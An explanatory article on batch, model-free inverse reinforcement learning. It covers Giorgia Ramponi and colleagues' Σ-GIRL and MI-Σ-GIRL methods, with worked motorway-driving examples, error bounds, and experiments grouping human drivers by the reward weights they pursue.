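# Giorgia Ramponi on batch inverse reinforcement learning with multiple intentions and non-stationary experts

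## Learning rewards from a fixed set of recorded behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses records of an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function the agent is pursuing, by finding one that would explain the behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, which is a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. The IRL literature calls the observed person or program the expert, even if its skill is imperfect.

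Two papers from the Politecnico di Milano study inverse reinforcement learning when the observer has a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more data. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, AISTATS, August 2020) considers groups of experts who may want different things. *Dealing with multiple experts and non-stationarity in inverse reinforcement learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, *Machine Learning*, 2021) applies the 2020 method to highway drivers, Twitter users and the operation of a dam, and extends it to an expert whose priorities change over the years. Giorgia Ramponi, then a doctoral student of Marcello Restelli, is the first author of the 2020 paper and the third of six on the 2021 paper. Amarildo Likmeta, Alberto Maria Metelli, Andrea Tirinzoni and Restelli worked on both papers, and Matteo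 Giuliani joined them for the second.

Ramponi has since worked on imitation learning among several interacting agents, including in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026), which she co-authored. She founded a research group at the University of Zurich in 2024. In 2025 the Swiss National Science Foundation gave her a Starting Grant for work on multi-agent learning without reward functions. It was one of 41 grants from 425 applications, according to the University of Zurich's *SNSF Starting Grant for Giorgia Ramponi*.

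### States, policies and rewards on a three-lane road

A driver on a three-lane motorway decides once a second whether to stay in her lane, move left or move right. The *state* is everything relevant to that decision at the time, including her lane, her speed and the gaps to the cars around her. The *action* is what she chooses. Her *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *trajectory* is one recorded sequence of states and actions. The *dynamics* of the environment determine which state follows from the current state and her action, and in this example they depend mostly on the other traffic.

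Drivers want several things at once, and few could write down exactly how they trade one against another. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), used driving as their example of this difficulty, and modelled the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Both Milan papers do the same:

R(s, a) = ω · φ(s, a) = ω₁φ₁(s, a) + … + ω_qφ_q(s, a)

The features φ are measured quantities that may matter to the expert, and the weights ω give the importance of each. Each set of weights is one *intention*. Suppose two features matter to the driver. The first is −1 in any second when she stays out of a free right-hand lane, and the second is −1 in any second when she changes lane. Each is 0 otherwise.

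She cares about the whole trip, so the quantity she maximises is the expected *discounted return*, J. It is the expected sum of the rewards at times t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, each multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Because the reward is a weighted sum, one can add up each feature separately and apply the weights at the end:

J = ω · ψ, where ψ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

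The vector ψ holds a policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. It depends on the policy and the dynamics of the road, but not on the weights.

In this example, γ = 0.9 and the driver starts in the middle lane, beside a right-hand lane that always stays free. The table gives the feature totals for three ways of driving and the return of each under two intentions.

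| What the driver does | ψ | J with ω = (0.8, 0.2) | J with ω = (0.05, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves right at once | (0, −1) | −0.20 | −0.95 |
| Waits two seconds, then moves right | (−1.9, −0.81) | −1.68 | −0.86 |
| Never moves | (−10, 0) | −8.00 | −0.50 |

A driver with the first intention should move over immediately. One with the second, who detests changing lanes, should stay where she is.

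In both papers, the weights must be non-negative and sum to one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies, so (0.8, 0.2) and (8, 2) describe the same driver. Fixing the sum keeps only one of these equivalent sets of weights and also rules out the useless case in which all weights are zero. Because weights can't be negative, whoever designs the features must decide beforehand whether each one counts for or against a policy. Lane changes are scored negatively here, so no choice of weights can reward them. The weights also depend on the features' units, so they can't be read as shares of the driver's concern. If each lane change were scored as −2 instead of −1, the first driver's weights would go from (0.8, 0.2) to about (0.89, 0.11), even though the driver's preferences hadn't changed.

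### What a reward offers, and why it is hard to pin down

*Behavioural cloning* learns from recordings by fitting a policy that predicts the expert's actions from the states, which is an ordinary supervised learning problem. Likmeta and colleagues note that this is usually simpler than learning a reward, but that the resulting policy seldom carries over to a different environment. The motorway driver's reward describes what she was trying to achieve, not just what she did on that motorway, so an engineer could use it to train a controller for a road with other traffic or for a different car.

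They are also interested in the reward itself. People often find it hard to explain exactly why they act as they do, and a recovered reward can reveal a trade-off that a human operator makes without stating it. A policy that only predicts the operator's next action is of little help here.

Many rewards fit the same behaviour. In the example, moving right at once is the best policy for every pair of weights that gives the free right-hand lane more than one eleventh of the total. A driver with weights (0.8, 0.2) and one with weights (0.2, 0.8) would therefore produce the same recordings on this road, however long an observer watched. Their best policies would differ if other traffic filled the right-hand lane after three seconds. The first driver should still move over, for a return of −0.2 against −2.17 for staying, while the second should now stay, for −0.54 against −0.8 for moving. An observer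 who had picked the wrong reward would find out only on the new road, where the reward was meant to be useful.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave IRL its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this problem degeneracy. In the extreme case, every action in every state earns the same reward, so every policy has the same return and is optimal, including the expert's. Better recordings do not solve the problem in general. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

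Ng and Russell dealt with this ambiguity by preferring, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. The Milan papers restrict the reward to a weighted combination of a few features. This removes the ambiguity of scale, but if one of the features never varies, it could take all the weight and produce a constant reward, which fits any behaviour. Ambiguity also makes results hard to check. Likmeta and colleagues observe that a recovered reward is especially difficult to judge when nobody can train a new policy on it and see how that policy behaves.

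### The batch and model-free requirements

Both papers assume that last situation. A *batch* method works from the recordings alone and cannot return to the environment to collect more data. A *model-free* method works without a description of the dynamics. This combination is common. In the case of driving, Ramponi and colleagues remark that it is unsafe to run a half-trained policy on a real road, and that the available recordings are typically too few to learn a good policy from them offline. Classrooms and hospitals impose similar limits, and Islam (2026) works under them in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, using records of students and patients.

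The word "truly" in the 2020 title rules out a looser sense of "batch". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that "batch" can also describe methods that gather fresh data in rounds, so its author prefers "offline" for learning from a fixed dataset.

Most earlier IRL methods do not meet these conditions. They propose a reward, work out the best policy for it, compare that policy with the expert's recordings, adjust the reward and start again. Each round requires solving a full planning or reinforcement learning problem, which takes either a model of the environment or the freedom to experiment in it.

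One example is the maximum-likelihood method in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011). For each candidate set of weights, it computes the long-run value of every action in every state by running a hundred rounds of a standard planning procedure, which requires the environment's transition probabilities. It then converts those values into action probabilities and adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more likely.

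Two later methods came closer to being batch and model-free, though Ramponi and colleagues judge that neither truly is. Relative Entropy IRL, which Abdeslam Boularias and colleagues published in 2011, avoids solving the planning problem but needs a second dataset from a policy that explores. In the motorway example, someone would have to drive while making random lane changes. In 2019, Vinamra Jain and colleagues published a version of the maximum-likelihood method that uses only the expert's recordings, but it still has to estimate an optimal policy from them for each candidate reward it tries. This method seems to meet the literal definition, but the objection is stronger in practice, because an expert's recordings contain little information about the actions the expert avoided.

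Economists independently developed methods for the same problem, estimating what motivates people from records of their successive choices, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that their model is the same as the one behind a large family of IRL methods. The limits of the classical dynamic discrete choice techniques include the number of variables they can handle and the need to estimate the dynamics.

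In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (2012), Klein, Geist and colleagues introduced what was, to their knowledge, the first IRL algorithm to run on expert trajectories alone. They treated the problem as classification, with states as the inputs and the expert's actions as the labels. Their classifier scores each action by a weighted sum of the features the expert would accumulate after taking it, and picks the action with the highest score. The weights that best reproduce the expert's choices become the reward weights. This requires estimating the features accumulated under the expert's own policy, which is much easier than finding the best policy for every candidate reward.

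The method's weak point is its handling of actions the expert never took. Scoring "move left" in a state where the driver always moved right requires knowing what would have followed, and the recordings do not contain that information. Klein and colleagues guessed that any other action merely delays the effect of the expert's usual one by a step. Their theoretical guarantee does not cover this guess, though it worked well in their test on a simulated three-lane highway. With about a hundred recorded transitions, the method matched an older algorithm that had the exact model of the simulator. A follow-up, *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013), replaced the single classification step with classification followed by regression, and again needed heuristics when only the expert's transitions were available.

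Likmeta and colleagues know of only one other family of truly batch model-free methods. These methods use how small changes in the expert's policy would affect the expert's return. Both Milan papers belong to this family.

### Several experts with different intentions

All this assumes one expert with one reward. In practice, recordings often come from many people, or from one person in different moods. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, who first posed the problem formally, describe a driver who wants to reach the shops safely one day and rushes to a meeting on another. If the driver labelled each trip with its purpose, an observer could treat the trips as separate IRL problems. Usually nobody supplies the labels, so the observer has to sort the trips by purpose and infer the purposes at the same time. Earlier work on multiple experts mostly assumed that they shared one reward and differed in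 reliability.

Ramponi and colleagues assume that each expert, rather than each trip, has one of k reward functions. There are m experts, with k no larger than m, and the observer knows which expert produced each trajectory. The task is to recover the weights of all k reward functions and determine which one each expert pursues. The observer must specify k in advance. Tying each expert to one reward also excludes a driver whose purpose varies from day to day. The 2021 paper addresses part of that problem by considering changing priorities.

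Grouping experts who share a reward provides more data for each estimate without mixing different aims. Running IRL separately for each expert would give poor estimates when there are few recordings per person. Pooling all the experts would provide plenty of data, but the estimated reward would be a blend that may not describe any of them.

Experts have to be grouped by intention, which can differ from grouping them by behaviour. Suppose two drivers both have the weights (0, 1), so they dislike changing lanes and do not care which lane they are in. One joins the motorway on the right and stays there. The other starts in the left-hand lane and stays there, beside a free lane. Their feature totals are (0, 0) and (−10, 0), so a program that sorts drivers by behaviour would put them in different groups. Yet both earn a return of 0, the highest possible under their shared reward.

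The opposite case, in which drivers want different things but behave identically, is harder. The drivers with weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) behave identically on the road with the permanently free lane, so no method can separate them using recordings from that road. Drivers can be grouped by intention only to the extent that their intentions lead to different behaviour in the recorded situations.

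Likmeta and colleagues suggest sorting drivers by reward so that a company training an autonomous car on human demonstrations can avoid copying those who tailgate or ignore the rules. The company could discard demonstrations from drivers with unsafe intentions before any cloning, or train a controller directly on the rewards that look safe. This screening is meant to catch drivers with the wrong priorities. It might still pass a driver who values a safe gap but misjudges distances, because the method assumes that each expert pursues his own reward well.

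## Recovering one reward from noisy gradient estimates

Gradient-based inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert's policy is the best available for the expert's own reward. A small change to such a policy cannot raise the return, so the slope of the return is zero there. The slope depends on the reward weights, so an observer who can estimate the slope from recordings can look for weights that make it zero. Pirotta and Restelli's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization* (2016) turned this idea into an algorithm called Gradient Inverse Reinforcement Learning (GIRL). The 2020 paper extends it to Σ-GIRL, which accounts for the uncertainty in each part of the slope estimate.

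### From recordings to a Jacobian

The observer first uses behavioural cloning, choosing a family of policies with d adjustable parameters θ and finding the values that make the recorded actions most probable. The action probabilities must vary smoothly with θ, and the policy must be somewhat random. If an expert always takes the same action in the same state, the observer has to add artificial noise or use a model of the environment.

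The next step is to estimate the Jacobian, ∇ψ(θ). It has a row for each of the d policy parameters and a column for each of the q reward features. Each entry gives the rate at which one feature's expected total changes as one parameter increases. The observer can estimate it from n trajectories without trying out a changed policy:

G_uv = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ [ Σ_{l ≤ t} ∂ log π_θ(aₗ | sₗ) / ∂θ_u ] γᵗ φ_v(sₜ, aₜ)

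Here G is the estimate, and the states and actions come from trajectory i. The term in square brackets measures how much a small increase in parameter u would have raised the log-probability of the actions up to time t. The entry is positive if high values of feature v tend to follow actions that the increase makes more likely. The dynamics don't appear because changing the policy doesn't change them.

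The estimate is noisy, and subtracting a suitable baseline from the feature values reduces the noise. In a two-dimensional control task, Pirotta and Restelli found that GIRL recovered the weights more accurately from ten trajectories with a baseline than from 1,000 without one.

For the motorway driver beside the permanently free lane, the Jacobian is small enough to write out. Suppose she moves over with probability p each second, so p is the only policy parameter. With γ = 0.9 as before, her feature totals are −(1 − p)/(0.1 + 0.9p) for staying out of the free lane and −p/(0.1 + 0.9p) for changing lanes. Differentiating them gives the one-row Jacobian (1, −0.1)/(0.1 + 0.9p)². Raising p improves the first total ten times as fast as it worsens the second.

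### The zero-gradient condition

Because J = ω · ψ(θ), the gradient of the return is ∇ψ(θ)ω. If θ is optimal for the expert's weights and does not lie at the edge of its allowed range, then

∇ψ(θ)ω = 0.

The expert's weights therefore lie in the Jacobian's null space, the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero. For the driver, this means ω₁ = 0.1ω₂, so the weights are (1/11, 10/11). A driver with these weights doesn't care whether she moves over, which would explain why she does it at random.

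Pirotta and Restelli relate the condition to trade-offs between objectives. When non-negative weights cancel the gradient, no small change of policy can, to first order, improve all the feature totals at once. The weights give the rate at which the expert could trade one total for another.

The null space gives a single answer only if it has exactly one dimension, which means that the Jacobian has rank q − 1. A policy with too few parameters leaves many possible answers, as does a constant or duplicate feature. Pirotta and Restelli remove such features first.

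Sampling noise usually causes the opposite problem, where no allowed weights satisfy every equation. For example, if an expert has two features, two policy parameters and true weights (0.5, 0.5), each row of the true Jacobian must be a multiple of (1, −1). If the estimated rows are (1, −1) and (3, −1), the first requires equal weights and the second requires ω₂ to be three times ω₁. Only the zero vector satisfies both, and it is not allowed.

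### GIRL and Σ-GIRL

The estimated gradient may not reach zero, so GIRL minimises its norm, ‖Gω‖, over non-negative weights that sum to one. This problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the global minimum. Under the resulting reward, the expert has the least reason to change policy.

The weakness of this remedy is that it gives precise and very uncertain entries equal weight. Ramponi and colleagues instead look for a nearby Jacobian that has a null space and could plausibly have produced the estimate. Since G is an average over n trajectories, it is approximately Gaussian around the true Jacobian, with covariance Σ/n. The dq × dq matrix Σ describes how the errors in the entries vary together.

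Σ-GIRL searches for weights ω and a corrected Jacobian M such that Mω = 0 and the likelihood of G is as high as possible. Moving a precise entry lowers the likelihood a lot, while moving an uncertain entry lowers it only a little, so the uncertain entries move most. For fixed weights the best M has a closed form, which leaves a problem in ω alone:

minimise (Gω)ᵀ [ (ω ⊗ I_d)ᵀ Σ (ω ⊗ I_d) ]⁻¹ (Gω)

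Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product and I_d is the d × d identity matrix. The term in square brackets is n times the covariance of Gω, so the objective measures how far the gradient is from zero relative to its uncertainty. The same likelihood is later used to group experts and to find when one expert's priorities change.

The square bracket changes with ω, so the problem is not convex in general, and a solver may stop at a local minimum. Ramponi and colleagues prove convexity when Σ = 1_q1_qᵀ ⊗ Q, where 1_q is a column of q ones and Q is a positive definite d × d matrix. In this form, all the entries in a row share one error, and the square bracket equals Q because the weights sum to one. With Q = I_d, the problem is the same as GIRL with the squared norm. The form is an idealisation because it makes Σ singular when there are two or more features, while the general formula assumes a positive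 definite Σ. The paper bounds how much the objective changes when this form is used to approximate a general covariance.

In the example, let the row (1, −1) have variance 0.01 and the row (3, −1) variance 1, with Q = diag(0.01, 1). Then GIRL minimises

(ω₁ − ω₂)² + (3ω₁ − ω₂)²

while Σ-GIRL minimises

(ω₁ − ω₂)²/0.01 + (3ω₁ − ω₂)²/1.

| Method | Weights | Gradient left in the precise row | Gradient left in the noisy row |
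|---|---|---|---|
| GIRL | (0.30, 0.70) | −0.40 (4 standard errors) | 0.20 (0.2 standard errors) |
| Σ-GIRL | (0.49, 0.51) | −0.02 (0.2 standard errors) | 0.96 (about 1 standard error) |

The noisy row has larger entries, so it largely determines GIRL's result. Σ-GIRL stays close to the (0.5, 0.5) that the precise row implies. Its corrected Jacobian has rows of about (1.02, −0.98) and (2.04, −1.96), so nearly all of the correction is in the noisy row.

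### The error bound

Ramponi and colleagues bound the expected distance between the recovered weights ω̂ and the expert's weights ω^E:

E‖ω̂ − ω^E‖₂ ≤ √( 16dq‖Σ‖₂ / (s²n) )

Here d is the number of policy parameters, q is the number of reward features, n is the number of trajectories, and ‖Σ‖₂ is the largest eigenvalue of the noise covariance. The symbol s is the (q − 1)th singular value of the true Jacobian, which is small when the recorded behaviour barely distinguishes the expert's weights from some other weights. Quadrupling the number of trajectories halves the bound.

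The theorem has these assumptions:

- Σ-GIRL uses the true covariance.
- Only one set of weights satisfies the zero-gradient condition.
- The true Jacobian and the corrected one both have rank q − 1, and s is positive.
- The Jacobian estimate is unbiased.

It does not require Gaussian noise, but users normally have to estimate the covariance from the same trajectories. Cloning may also violate the last assumption, because the trajectories come from the expert's policy while the formula for G uses the clone's probabilities.

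The bound is more useful for showing how quickly the error falls with more data than for guaranteeing accuracy on a small dataset. If the true rows in the worked example were (1, −1) and (2, −2), the bound would be about 3.6, even though two sets of weights can never be more than √2 apart. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,280 times as many trajectories.

### Two tests with a single expert

The first test by Ramponi and colleagues is a two-dimensional linear-quadratic control task in which the agent has to reach the origin without using large actions. The four reward features, weighted equally, are the negative squares of the two state coordinates and the two action coordinates. The expert's average action is a linear function of the state, with gains computed exactly, and its actions include random noise with variance 0.1 in one dimension and 2 in the other.

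Over 100 runs, Σ-GIRL recovered more accurate weights than GIRL and Relative Entropy IRL (REIRL), and policies optimised for its rewards earned higher returns in the original task. REIRL did worse despite its extra dataset of random actions. Ramponi and her colleagues chose the unequal noise to make the benefit of modelling uncertainty easy to see, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to tasks with more even noise.

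The second test uses a continuous gridworld, where an agent starts at a random position and must reach a goal in as few steps as possible while avoiding a region at the border. The policy draws horizontal and vertical moves from a Gaussian whose mean depends on a 9 × 9 grid of radial basis functions. Two reward features indicate whether the agent is at the border or in the centre, and a third penalises large moves. The expert weights these features in the ratio 1 : 100 : 0.

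Across 20 runs, Σ-GIRL recovered almost exactly the right weights from 30 trajectories. GIRL also found good weights, so most of the success here comes from the gradient approach they share. REIRL and CSI, the cascaded supervised method of Klein, Piot and colleagues, did significantly worse, and CSI could not produce suitable weights at all. Comparing weights is somewhat unfair to CSI because, as Pirotta and Restelli point out, it is designed only to find a reward that makes the expert nearly optimal. But policies trained on CSI's rewards also earned poor returns.

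The gridworld also shows that the covariance is hard to estimate. With 81 parameters for each direction of movement and three features, the Jacobian has 486 entries. A full covariance estimated from 30 trajectories would have rank 29 at most and could not be inverted. Ramponi and colleagues use a standard correction in such cases, so the noise model reflects the correction as well as the data.

### Suboptimal experts and the second-order check

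Even with perfect data, the method can recover the wrong weights if the expert makes mistakes. For example, a motorway driver with weights (0.8, 0.2) should move right at once but hesitates in one second out of twenty. Her clone has p = 0.95, and the Jacobian is still a multiple of (1, −0.1). The gradient vanishes at (1/11, 10/11), so the method gives lane changes ten times as much weight as the free lane. If she never hesitated, p would be 1, at the edge of its range, and the gradient for her true weights would be 0.78 instead of zero.

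This example is harsh because its only parameter controls the driver's randomness. The linear-quadratic test avoids the problem because its policy has a fixed amount of noise and only the average action is adjusted. GIRL has also worked with an imperfect expert. In Pirotta and Restelli's mountain-car test, the expert took a random action one time in ten. A fast variant of GIRL beat its competitors with very few samples and ranked in the middle with more.

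Pirotta and Restelli give three reasons why there may be no weights that cancel the gradient. The expert's reward may not be expressible in the chosen features, the expert may be suboptimal, or there may be too few recordings. They say GIRL still returns the reward that best explains the behaviour, meaning the one that requires the smallest change in the policy. But they warn that the answer is reliable only if the remaining gradient is small, and that what counts as small depends on the problem.

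The minimum of Σ-GIRL's objective offers a way to judge this. Multiplied by n, it should be around d − q + 1 if sampling noise is the only reason the gradient isn't zero. In the worked example, d − q + 1 equals 1 and the minimum is 0.96. A much larger value would point to a suboptimal expert or missing features, but wouldn't show which. The hesitant driver would still pass this test, because her gradient is exactly zero at the wrong weights.

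A zero gradient is also only a necessary condition for an optimum, because it occurs at minima and saddle points too, where the expert could do better by changing policy. Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), add a second-order criterion based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the return. Where the gradient is zero and the Hessian is negative definite, a small policy change in any direction lowers the return. Among the rewards that make the gradient zero, they prefer the one for which the return falls most sharply when the policy changes.

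Optimising the curvature exactly takes a lot of computation, so Metelli and colleagues use a shortcut. Their algorithm builds its own reward features from the recordings and estimates a Hessian for each. It discards features that curve upward in some directions and downward in others, reverses the sign of those that curve only upward, and weights all the remaining features by the trace of their Hessians. In a simulated taxi task, a standard learning algorithm improved faster with the recovered reward than with the true one. This is evidence that the recovered reward is useful for training, but it does not show that the method found what the expert wanted. The constructed features are also harder to interpret than features such as "lane changes" or "distance from the car ahead".

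The second-order check would detect the problem in the hesitant driver example. With weights (1/11, 10/11), every value of p earns the same return, so the curvature is zero and her policy is no better than any other. Σ-GIRL does not include this check. When the null space has only one dimension, the check could warn of the problem but not supply better weights.

### The full set of compatible rewards

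Later theory asks which rewards are compatible with an expert before choosing one. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues characterised this set in 2021 for finite states and actions, without assuming a short list of features. As Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, each compatible reward has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

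where s′ is the next state and V assigns a number to each state. The V terms add the same amount to every policy's return from a given starting state, so they do not affect which policy is best. The term ζ is a non-negative penalty, and it is zero for any action that the expert sometimes takes. The expert's behaviour shows that the avoided actions are no better than the chosen ones, but not whether they are slightly worse or disastrous.

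Less skilled experts can help answer that. Suppose an optimal agent chooses action 1 and a second agent chooses action 2, and the observer knows the second agent loses at most ξ. Poiani and colleagues show that, in a simple case, the reward for action 1 can then exceed the reward for action 2 by at most ξ. The second agent is informative only if it behaves differently from the optimal one and performs nearly as well.

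Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the requirement for an optimal expert. They keep only the rewards under which each demonstrator stays within a declared margin of optimal. In a 20 × 20 gridworld with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the optimal policy's loss under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The loss for a maximum-entropy method barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550. The approach needs the margins as input, and Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them when they are unknown.

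*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no test of a reward's compatibility with a graded score, the gap in return between the best policy for that reward and the expert's policy. GIRL's gradient norm is also graded, but it measures only the local slope, which can be zero even when a very different policy would do much better.

Observing experts in different environments can narrow the set further. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a rank condition that determines whether experts with different environments or discount factors identify the reward up to a constant, in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They extend the condition to rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They also prove a negative result for environments with exogenous variables, which are common in practice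 and unaffected by the agent's actions.

Ramponi returned to this problem in November 2026 as a co-author of *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026). In this paper, the observer chooses the environments in which the expert gives demonstrations. The algorithm first cycles through the available environments, then picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Its error across these environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. In a new environment, some error may remain even after unlimited demonstrations in the old ones.

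Their experiments qualify the usual argument that rewards transfer better than cloned policies. After 100 demonstrations in randomly generated environments of widely varying similarity, they measured the worst loss of return in 1,000 unseen environments. IRL from a single environment lost 0.244, worse than behavioural cloning at 0.200, while the two-phase method lost 0.136. In a separate test with 100 mazes, choosing mazes actively from the start matched the result of cycling through them with 20 demonstrations instead of 100. The active method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal, because the expert's aimless wandering showed that the other squares were all worth the same. The method needs an expert who will perform on request, so it cannot be used with a fixed set of recordings.

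## Grouping demonstrators by the reward they pursue

To pool recordings from experts who share a reward, an observer has to work out which experts share one while also estimating the rewards. Ramponi and colleagues do both at once with MI-Σ-GIRL, a multiple-intention version of Σ-GIRL.

### Alternating between groups and rewards

The observer supplies a separate dataset for each of the m experts and chooses the number of groups, k. The method first clones each expert's policy and estimates a Jacobian for each expert separately. Members of a group can therefore have quite different policies, as long as the same reward weights explain them all.

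An observer who knew the k rewards could easily group the experts, and one who knew the groups could use Σ-GIRL to find the rewards. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure for circular problems like this, starts from a random guess and alternates between two steps.

The E-step keeps the k sets of weights fixed and computes z_ij, the probability that expert i belongs to group j. Let Δ_ij be the value of the Σ-GIRL objective for expert i's data and group j's weights. It is a squared distance that measures how far the expert's gradient is from zero under that reward, relative to the noise. With n_i trajectories from expert i,

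z_ij = α_j exp(−n_i Δ_ij / 2) / Σ_h α_h exp(−n_i Δ_ih / 2)

where α_j is the current estimate of the share of experts in group j.

Suppose two groups have equal shares, and an expert with 10 trajectories has squared distances of 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The two exponentials are e^−0.5 and e^−2.5, so the first group is about 7.4 times as likely, and z is about 0.88 for the first group and 0.12 for the second. With 100 trajectories and the same distances, the ratio is e^20, or nearly 500 million to one.

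This certainty depends on a good estimate of the noise. If the observer underestimates the covariance by half, both distances double and the 0.88 becomes 0.98. The probabilities also compare the k rewards only with each other. Distances of 5.1 and 5.5 would give the same 0.88, even though neither reward fits the expert well.

The M-step keeps the probabilities fixed and updates the rewards. Each α_j becomes the average of z_ij over the experts, and each group's weights come from a weighted Σ-GIRL problem:

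minimise Σᵢ z_ij n_i Δᵢ(ω_j)

Here Δᵢ(ω_j) is the same squared distance, treated as a function of the weights. The expert in the example counts for 88% in the first group's problem and 12% in the second's. Experts with more trajectories also count more. The two steps repeat for a set number of rounds or until the results converge, without further interaction with the environment.

EM can settle on a poor answer if it starts from a bad guess. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, propose grouping the demonstrations by their feature totals and starting EM from those groups. They tested this on a gridworld with three intentions, using a maximum-entropy IRL method. EM took about 17 rounds on average from a random start, and three to five from the initial groups. The grouping error, where 0 is perfect, was 0.13 with a random start and 0.03 or 0.04 with the initial groups. The likelihoods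 were almost the same, so someone who checked only the model's fit could miss the bad grouping.

Snoswell and colleagues report that the initial sorting also appears to work with Σ-GIRL. But this sorting can separate experts who share a reward, such as the two lane-keeping drivers with totals of (0, 0) and (−10, 0), and EM then has to regroup them.

### Different routes around the puddles

The first test of MI-Σ-GIRL uses simulated agents, so the correct groups are known. The agents cross a gridworld with puddles from a fixed start to a goal. The three reward features concern the goal, the puddles and all other states. One group weights the features equally and walks straight through the puddles, while the other weights them in the ratio 1 : 10 : 1 and avoids the puddles.

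The second group contains three agents with equally good policies. One goes up first, another goes down first, and the third picks between the two at random. All three then follow the border. A program that groups by behaviour could easily separate them.

Ramponi and colleagues set k to 2 and varied the number of trajectories per agent from 5 to 100. Over 20 runs, MI-Σ-GIRL grouped the agents more accurately than MLIRL, the maximum-likelihood method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. It was also roughly 50 to 60 times faster, taking 1.21–1.51 seconds against 61–93. MLIRL has to plan again for each candidate reward, whereas MI-Σ-GIRL reuses the same Jacobians. The task suited MLIRL less well because the experimenters had to convert the agents' continuous actions into a few discrete ones. They also kept the settings from the 2011 paper.

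The speed advantage may not extend to large problems. Snoswell and colleagues ran a test on taxi routes in Porto, whose road network has 292,604 segments, but left out Σ-GIRL and MLIRL because of the methods' computational complexity.

The gridworld test also shows why grouping matters. Σ-GIRL recovered the wrong weights when it used only the trajectories of the agent that goes up first, but it recovered the right ones when it also used those of the agent that goes down first.

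Pooling averages out noise and can also combine agents whose policies rule out different rewards. Suppose one expert's Jacobian has the single row (1, −1, 0), which requires only that the first two weights be equal. If another expert's single row is (0, 1, −1), the last two weights must be equal as well. Together, these constraints leave only the weights (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which neither expert would determine alone.

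### Ten drivers on a simulated motorway

For the highway study, Likmeta and colleagues recorded ten people driving in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, through a 3D interface. Each person provided 50 trajectories of 40 seconds, for a total of about five and a half hours across all ten drivers. An automatic controller handled the speed and kept a safe distance, so the drivers only decided, ten times a second, whether to stay in lane, move left or move right.

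The reward has three features, all of them penalties:

- *Free right* applies at every time step when the driver could move into the lane to the right.
- *Lane change* is a single penalty of 30 at the start of each change, because a change takes 30 time steps and the driver can't interrupt it.
- *Distance in front* is 0 when there is no car ahead and gets worse as the gap shrinks. It also stands in for speed, because the controller slows the car when the gap becomes too small.

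The cloned policies were small neural networks with eight hidden units. Lane changes were rare, so Likmeta and colleagues repeated those examples during training. The clones predicted the drivers' actions well, except for one driver whose choices seemed more random. With k = 4, MI-Σ-GIRL produced these groups:

| Group | Drivers | Free right | Lane change | Distance in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
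| 1 | Alice, Eve, Grace | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Bob, Carol, Chuck, Dan, Erin | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| 3 | Craig | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Judy | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

Likmeta and colleagues consider the drivers in the first group the best. These drivers keep right and move out to overtake slow cars. Drivers in the second group rarely use the right-hand lane and focus on keeping up their speed. Craig moves right as soon as he can, while Judy tends to keep right but changes lane less often and takes longer to decide.

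Judy's weights penalize each lane change by 0.81 × 30 = 24.3 and each time step beside a free right-hand lane by 0.19. Ignoring discounting, she would accept about 13 seconds in the wrong lane to avoid one change.

Drivers in the other groups may still change lanes carefully, even though their weights for lane changes are zero. A pointless change already slows them down or leaves a free lane on their right, so their behaviour can be explained without a separate penalty.

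#### Comparison with grouping by behaviour

Likmeta and colleagues also grouped the drivers with k-means, a standard clustering method, using only their average feature totals. With four groups, k-means put Alice, Eve and Grace with Bob and Dan, Craig with Judy, Carol with Erin, and Chuck alone. They argue that this mixes careful drivers with fast ones and separates Chuck from people with the same aims.

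The two approaches give different results, but the comparison doesn't show which is right, because nobody knows the drivers' true rewards. Craig and Judy, for instance, have very different weights, but neither ever moved left in the recordings.

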